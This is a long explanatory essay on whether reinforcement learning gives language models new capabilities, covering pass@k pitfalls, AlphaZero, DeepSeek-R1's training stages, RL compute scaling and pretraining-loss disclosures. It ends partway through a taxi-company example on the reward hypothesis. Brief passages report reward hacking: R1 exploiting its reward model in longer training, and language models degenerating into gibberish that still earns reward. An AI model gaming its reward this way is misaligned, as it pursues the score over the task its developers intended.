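Lucky guesses can distort comparisons at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If one attempt in ten ended in a random number from that range, a model would solve about 10% of problems by luck within 1,024 attempts and 56% within 8,192. This could favour base models, because RL makes final answers less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL roughly halved the entropy (a measure of spread) of a model's final answers.

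Yue and colleagues read worked solutions to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the RL model had one to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one in 5 of 6 clear cases, and the RL model in 4 of 6. Base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they make mathematics results at thousands of attempts less trustworthy.

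A high pass@k score is also of little benefit to users unless they have an answer key or a reliable checker to identify the correct attempt. On the 2024 AIME, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced a correct answer within 16 attempts on 36.7% of problems. Its most common answer was correct on only 16.7%, compared with 26.7% for the RL model's.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Take a longer version of the earlier 20-step task, with 100 steps that must all succeed. At 99% per step, the whole task succeeds $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. At 95%, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time:

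| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 100 steps | Pass@1,024 | Attempts needed for a 37% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | nearly 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 77 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 2.7% | about 17,000 |

If RL raised the success rate per step from 95% to 99%, pass@1,024 would barely change, and a researcher relying on it would report no new capability, even though the model would go from almost always failing in a single attempt to succeeding more than a third of the time. If RL instead raised the rate per step from 90% to 95%, pass@1,024 would rise from 2.7% to 99.8%, much as pass@128 did in the 20-step example.

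*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as a new capability if the model failed at it before RL despite exhaustive sampling, even if RL only made familiar steps more reliable. This definition is reasonable for practical purposes, since nobody can run a long project 17,000 times and keep the best result, and many real actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone and tried again.

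The calculation overstates the need for RL when errors can be caught along the way. If a program could check each step and let the model retry failed steps, a model with a 95% success rate per step would finish the 100 steps in about 105 tries on average. RL's gain in reliability matters most on tasks where mistakes are hard to detect until the end, but those tasks also provide the least feedback for RL.

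## Agents trained by reinforcement learning without human text

Reinforcement learning (RL) has produced superhuman Go players that began with random moves and never saw a human game. They learned even though a game of Go gives certain feedback only at the end, perhaps a hundred moves after the mistake that decided it. People who want to replace pretraining with RL rely heavily on this precedent, because the language models in the comparisons so far were all pretrained first.

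### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, started from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then improved it by RL and trained a second network to predict the winner. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Another, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

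Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has one network, which starts with random parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, its prediction of the result. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The number of simulations that pass through each move determines an improved set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the result $z$ is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training reduces

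$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters.

Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 50% each, and the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on the first. If the target probabilities are proportional to these counts, they become 75% and 25%, and training moves the network's probabilities towards them. The improved network then guides a stronger search. The second term of the loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, but its targets come from the program's own search instead of from a person. Each move also gets its own target, whereas GRPO applies one result to a whole attempt.

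Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called it AlphaZero. Its opponents included Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs in those games. Each match had 100 games:

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) against AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
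| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3 days), Go | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and some handcrafted inputs:

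| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |

Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, which is 77% of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's remaining 327-point lead is still large, giving it an expected win rate of about 87% against Master. But Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not stop RL from reaching a superhuman level.

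Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to predict human moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

### Rules, opponents and winners

Board games gave these programs exact rules, a suitable opponent and an unambiguous result. With exact rules, a program can work out the consequences of a move without making it. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, and searching added more than 2,100 points.

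In self-play, a program always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so even random play produces wins to learn from. The rules determine the winner, so the program can't earn the reward without winning.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, reduced the need for known rules by planning with a learned model of each game. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, but still needed the real game to provide experience and score the results.

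### Why each network played one game

AlphaZero was a general method for training networks that each played one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and represented the board and moves according to that game's rules. They kept the other settings the same, apart from the amount of random exploration. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. That is true of the training method but not of any single network.

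Patel raised this limitation with Sutton, citing Toby Ord's observation that the same was true of MuZero. Ord wondered whether rewards contain so little information that RL can teach only one thing at a time. Sutton replied that the developers had set it up that way: "It was not their ambition to have one agent across those games." He sees chess and Atari as different situations within one world, and thinks a single agent could encounter both, as a person does.

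AlphaZero's search produced a training target for every move, which supports Sutton's position on how much information reinforcement learning provides. Scarce rewards therefore probably do not explain why each network played only one game. The experiments do not show whether skill at one game would help with another, because no network was trained on more than one.

Sutton is pessimistic about such transfer with current methods. He told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that when a network generalises well, it is because researchers found a design that does. Training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. Patel cited language models' progress from simple addition to Olympiad problems as a counterexample, but Sutton objected that nobody knows what those models had already been trained on. The small-model experiments partly answer his objection,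 because Zhang and colleagues controlled the pretraining data and still found that RL extended a skill to a setting that made up only 1% of that data.

### Whether text prediction traps a model

Han and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from AlphaZero than Sutton does. Their position paper, later retitled *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argues that next-token prediction leaves a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning, a state that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. Text often gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can reduce its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Han and colleagues argue that later RL explores too close to such habits to escape them.

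They tested the idea on a 9×9 Go board, about a quarter of the area of a full one. One player learned by RL from scratch. Others first imitated games by the top 100 human players, and some of these then trained by RL with a penalty for drifting from the imitation:

| Opponent | Win rate of the player trained by RL from scratch |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a drift penalty of 0.5 | 92% |
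| Imitation, then RL with a drift penalty of 0.1 | 66% |

The advantage of starting from scratch shrank as the penalty weakened, so the penalty may have caused much of the trap. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of player could reach the same optimal policy. They include the penalty because language models trained without one can degenerate into gibberish that still earns reward. But developers can loosen the penalty without removing it, as Nvidia's researchers did in their prolonged training runs.

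A second experiment tested Qwen 1.5B, a language model, on multiple-choice questions about which vector is perpendicular to a given one. For the vector [−2, −1, 0], the answer is [0, 0, 2], because multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives zero. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's test accuracy from 89% to 93%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised training accuracy to 100% but lowered test accuracy to 80%.

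Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment does not test whether pretraining is harmful. The SFT examples gave only the final answer, which taught the model to skip its working and left RL with no reasoning steps to reinforce. This is a good argument against training on bare answers, but it applies less to worked solutions, which widened the range of problems models could solve in comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues.

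Han and colleagues also asked models to write simple programs in two unusual languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Befunge program runs along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompts explained the full rules and included examples. The table compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model trained extensively by RL after pretraining:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word, with 10 examples | 13% | 65% |
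| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word, with 10 examples | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |

These scores are not evidence of a limit on current models, because OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has since replaced it several times. Even at the time, they did not favour abandoning pretraining, since the best model at Brainfuck combined pretraining with RL and the test included no model trained by RL from scratch.

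Two earlier findings make Han and colleagues hopeful that skills from synthetic tasks could transfer to language. Training on code before ordinary text is a common way to improve reasoning, and other researchers found that a network with mostly random parameters could solve simple algorithmic tasks when only its embedding layers were trained. Han and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the middle layers of a network trained on synthetic tasks and replacing the layers that handle input and output. But models usually learn code by predicting what people wrote, so the first finding supports structured data more than RL. Han and colleagues concede that badly chosen synthetic tasks could restrict exploration just as text might.

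### Training across many worlds

DeepMind's XLand project in 2021 was a more direct attempt to train one broad agent without human text. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and games within them, such as bringing one coloured object near another while an opponent interfered. The agents practised about 3.4 million tasks in 4,000 worlds. Without further training, they could take part in nearly all the new generated tasks in the evaluation and play some games that people had designed, such as hide-and-seek. In unfamiliar tasks, they often moved objects around until something worked. AdA, a successor from 2023, improved over a few attempts at a new task about as quickly as human players did.

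Training on varied tasks let the agents apply some of what they learned to new tasks. AlphaZero never had to do this because it used a separate network for each game. However, the agents' worlds all shared the same physics, kinds of object and format for goals. The agents learned to handle new combinations of these elements, but their training could not have taught them to read a contract or diagnose an illness.

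In DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, DeepMind researchers including Junhyuk Oh and David Silver tried to find a general learning algorithm. Many agents learned in a range of environments, and a second training process used their results to improve the rule that updated them. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed algorithms, including MuZero, on a standard set of Atari games. It also worked well in games not used to discover it.

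Only the learning rule transferred. A new agent still began each unfamiliar game without any skill and needed rewards from the game. A better rule could make RL from scratch more efficient, but it does not give an agent any knowledge of the world.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and joined the board of a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest ever seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. It aims to build superintelligence through RL. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Computer Weekly, 2026) calls its planned systems "superlearners".

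Oh will run reinforcement learning at the company, whose other recruits include Chris Apps and Wojciech Czarnecki. The company has confirmed the appointments. All three worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for learning without human data, because it began by imitating recorded human games. The company's funding and staff show that investors take the approach seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

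Sutton and Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify* (Cole, 2026) reports that the three firms led a funding round, announced in November, for an undisclosed amount. Flying Fish Ventures, an early investor in Ineffable, also took part.

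Oak Lab plans to do more than scale up AlphaZero. Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, 2026). He and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they first want networks to keep learning from a single stream of experience without losing what they already know. They then want agents to form their own abstractions, such as taking a flight between two cities, and use them to plan.

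To prevent forgetting, they would give each parameter its own learning rate, which the system would also learn. Most parameters would barely change when the network trained on a new example, so old knowledge would survive. They would also keep adding units with random parameters and let training determine which are useful. This idea comes from continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* before founding the lab. That work addresses continual learning and does not demonstrate a general agent.

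Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Javed called this impossible with current technology because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton's estimate assumes that computing efficiency will double every 18 months and so improve about a hundredfold in ten years. To reach 20 watts by then, the lab would need a design that could run on about 2,000 watts today.

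Sutton also disagrees with Han and colleagues because he objects to synthetic data. He argues that any world that people program will be tiny compared with the real one, so an agent has to keep learning after training. Javed accepts that simulators are useful, but wants agents to build and correct their own from experience. He also says that this experience should include learning about human culture.

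### From games to open-ended work

AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass people at a task without first learning from human examples. It is much weaker evidence that RL can produce general capability without them, because most kinds of work lack the conditions that made AlphaZero's training possible.

The amount of practice required would be a serious obstacle outside games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. If each attempt at a job took a day, 5,000 agents working in parallel would need almost three years to make as many attempts, or about 80 years if each took a month. Better algorithms might need far fewer attempts, but an agent working in the real world also can't try out 1,600 alternatives before each action, as AlphaGo Zero did in simulation.

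A simulator could help with both problems. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, pointed out that many newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must first build the simulator and then keep correcting it where it differs from real roads. Formal mathematics is easier because a proof checker provides exact rules and a clear result. But even DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems in formal mathematics, started from a pretrained language model.

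Agents trained without human text also lack factual knowledge, which is a deeper difficulty than the number of attempts they need. AlphaZero independently found the 12 most common human chess openings during self-play because the merits of an opening follow from the rules of the game. No amount of computing power would let an agent work out the vocabulary of French, the side effects of a drug or the terms of a client's contract from any rules it could be given at the start. It would have to observe these facts or learn them from someone who had.

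An agent that works with people also needs to predict them. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, but this didn't matter because its only task was to win. A lawyer or teacher would do the job badly without being able to anticipate how people think. An agent could learn this through years of conversation, but it would learn much faster by reading, which would mean training on human text.

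## Evidence from frontier systems: how far gains from reinforcement learning spread

The developers of leading AI systems pretrain them on human text and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), much of it on tasks where a program can check the result. They rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects of the two stages. DeepSeek, the company behind V3 and R1, published an unusually full account, which describes a model that went straight from pretraining to RL.

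### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe making R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

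DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

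R1-Zero is among the clearest evidence of what RL adds to a large model, because RL was the only change between the two AIME scores. But V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this exposure with enabling the base model to generate plausible solutions, which RL could then find and reinforce. The AIME scores also don't show how many of the problems V3-Base could have solved with hundreds of attempts.

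R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, its working was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3-Base and alternated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL:

1. SFT on thousands of solutions that R1-Zero had generated, rewritten by people and by V3 in a clearer style.
2. RL with the same kinds of reward as before, plus one for keeping to a single language. This extra reward slightly lowered performance.
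3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning solutions, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
4. RL that combined the earlier rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows scores after each stage, in per cent:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
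| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

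After stage 1, the model had trained on only a few thousand worked solutions, yet its AIME score had risen about 70% as much as R1-Zero's. Copying R1-Zero's skill therefore took far less training than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that Stage 2 used only reasoning tasks, with rewards that a program could compute, which makes it a useful test of transfer. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME, 19 on code editing and 10 on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.3 on instruction-following. On ArenaHard, another test scored by a judge's preferences, the score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

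The gains therefore reached some tasks outside the training set, but mostly ones similar to those in it. DeepSeek's RL questions included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so even the gain on MMLU-Pro may partly reflect practice with the format. The 10-point rise in factual recall only brought the model back to about R1-Zero's level, and it is not obvious how rewarding correct mathematics would teach facts.

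The pattern reversed in stage 4, once the reward included helpfulness. Scores rose by 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but by less than 2 on AIME. Part of the ArenaHard gain may have come from training suited to that benchmark, because the researchers used ArenaHard's prompt format when they had V3 judge the training pairs for the helpfulness reward model.

Skill at programming contests also carried over only partly to ordinary software work. R1 outperformed 96% of human competitors in Codeforces programming contests, but Guo and colleagues report no huge improvement over V3 on software engineering tests. They had done little RL on software engineering tasks because each attempt took so long to evaluate. They expected more RL on these tasks to improve the results, but such a gain would not show that skills transfer to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

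In the small-model experiments, RL mostly built on settings and skills that were already in the model's training, which suggests one reason for this pattern. A large pretraining corpus contains at least a little of almost everything, so RL on a large model has more to build on. To improve performance on a given task, RL still has to reward something close enough to it.

### Returns to more compute

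By Lambert's figures, the RL for R1 used about 5% as many GPU hours as the pretraining of V3. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models used about 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A July 2025 chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point by October 2025.

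More RL compute brings predictable but diminishing gains. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) presents a recipe called ScaleRL and fits its results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount $C$ of RL compute, $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU hours:

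| RL compute (GPU hours) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU hours comparing design choices. They then trained one model for 100,000 GPU hours, and a curve fitted to the early part of the run closely predicted the final result. Developers can therefore estimate the best performance a run could reach before completing it. That limit depends partly on the starting model: a larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. The curves track performance on problems like those in training, so they do not measure how far the skill spreads.

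Ord compared RL compute with inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate: the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

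Such growth was affordable only because RL started so small. If RL uses a fraction $r$ of the compute that pretraining uses, making RL ten times larger multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9%. When RL uses 10% as much, the same increase raises the total by 82%, and when the two are equal, the total becomes 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". By his rough estimate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more RL compute.

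Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord had little scaling data, and that RL had probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that RL lets models do some tasks they previously couldn't have done with any amount of inference compute.

Later evidence supports the point about efficiency. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Ord had estimated that pretraining a 2025 model took about $10^{25}$ operations. Models therefore kept improving with at most about ten times as much compute, so better methods and data must explain much of the progress. McCandlish's figure does not show whether those improvements came in pretraining or in RL.

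### What text prediction scores miss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. The companies were discussing whether to slow AI development by agreeing on limits based partly on loss, but the figures are also relevant to how much reinforcement learning contributes.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and assist people. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The figures he gives for OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, show how much it leaves out:

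| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The losses come from OpenAI's test on its own unpublished code. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, equivalent to about 42%, but o1 and o3 both score higher on the index, and o3 leads GPT-4o by more than twice as much as GPT-4.5 does. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

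Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. That is reasonable if it includes RL's indirect effect of making longer reasoning useful. Reasoning models write far more before they answer, about 30 times more in one of Ord's examples, and he finds that this accounted for most of the first reasoning models' improvement. At a fixed length, the gain from RL was notable but smaller. Comparing index scores cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning.

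Kaplan also warns that developers could improve their loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards RL. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes a post in which Kaplan's company says this "may be a more dangerous path". The warning assumes that developers could make substantial progress through RL without changing pretraining.

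### What still depends on pretraining

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining, which trains a predictor on a very large body of data, produces the intelligence that most other methods harness. His view is close to Lambert's elicitation theory.

OpenAI's figures support Pachocki for 2026 but not for earlier years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

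*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate and takes about eleven months at the new one. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 was the one that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures undermine the assumption in Ord's 2025 essay that progress from larger pretraining runs had stalled.

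The mathematical results could still depend heavily on RL, since OpenAI's recent models go through both kinds of training. The loss figures come from only a small held-out dataset of OpenAI's code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining continues to improve.

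Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that a model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI also reports that letting a model reason in writing does not lower its loss. Writing out more steps therefore does not replace everything a better base model provides.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without better text prediction. Among open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, capability rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether the prediction test used code, web pages or other text. This suggests about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. Possible causes include RL, longer reasoning and training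 on the outputs of stronger models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

### Several changes at once

A popular argument for RL is that progress accelerated when developers adopted it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. But o1 came out in September 2024, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

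nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that has continued since then, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount. If large-scale RL caused both changes, Anthropic simply got the benefit later. The competing explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents had become good enough to help its researchers build new models.

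Knowing when progress accelerated is not enough to decide between these explanations or to determine how much RL contributed. By late 2025, a company could have been running more RL, using better agents to write its training code, and improving its data at the same time. These changes also affect one another, since RL helped improve the agents, and better agents can speed up work on pretraining.

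A stronger test would train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL, then give them all the same tools and the same number of tokens to work with. The R1-Zero experiment comes close, but it compares only RL with no RL, and the model trained with RL also wrote longer answers. Repeating the test at the scale of a leading model would be expensive, and the developers who could afford it have little commercial reason to publish the results.

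### Uneven skills

The uneven abilities of current systems are another reason to doubt that RL on checkable tasks produces uniform general skill. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this unevenness in the company's own research. Between August and mid-October 2026, its coding agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for tasks of different lengths:

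| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These abilities are substantial and improving quickly. The agents also complete longer tasks more often than they would if errors simply accumulated. If a six-hour task were equivalent to two three-hour tasks in a row, a 46% success rate on each would give 21% for the whole, but the agents managed 35%. They may be correcting some of their mistakes, or researchers may be delegating the more straightforward long tasks. OpenAI cautions that the tasks researchers assign to agents may have changed since March, so the rise can't be attributed to improved capability alone.

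Whether a program can check the work does not explain the gap between 79% and 25%. Tests can show whether serving code runs and how fast it is, whereas noticing that a training run has gone wrong seems to require more judgement. Writing the code may involve more steps, unfamiliar internal systems and slow tests, all of which would make both the task and any RL on it harder. Besides a checker, developers using RL therefore need many suitable tasks, affordable attempts and a model that sometimes succeeds.

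Guo and colleagues say a dependable reward is hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. For these tasks, they relied on supervised examples from people and limited RL to a few hundred steps, because R1 began to exploit the reward model when trained for longer.

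## Proposals for where a general reward signal would come from

Writing is one of many tasks for which a dependable reward is hard to build. A generally capable system would also have to learn tasks such as teaching a child or running a business, where no program can check the result. A single number may not be able to express such goals, and it is unclear what would supply the number if people did not.

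### Whether a reward can express any goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

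1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the goal favours one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
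5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The value $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount. The first four axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. They already guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the agent's whole history.

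A limit on average risk breaks the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while expecting no more than two accidents a year:

| Plan | Earnings | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | $200,000 | 2 |
| Drive fast | $300,000 | 3 |
| Leave the taxis parked | $0 | 0 |

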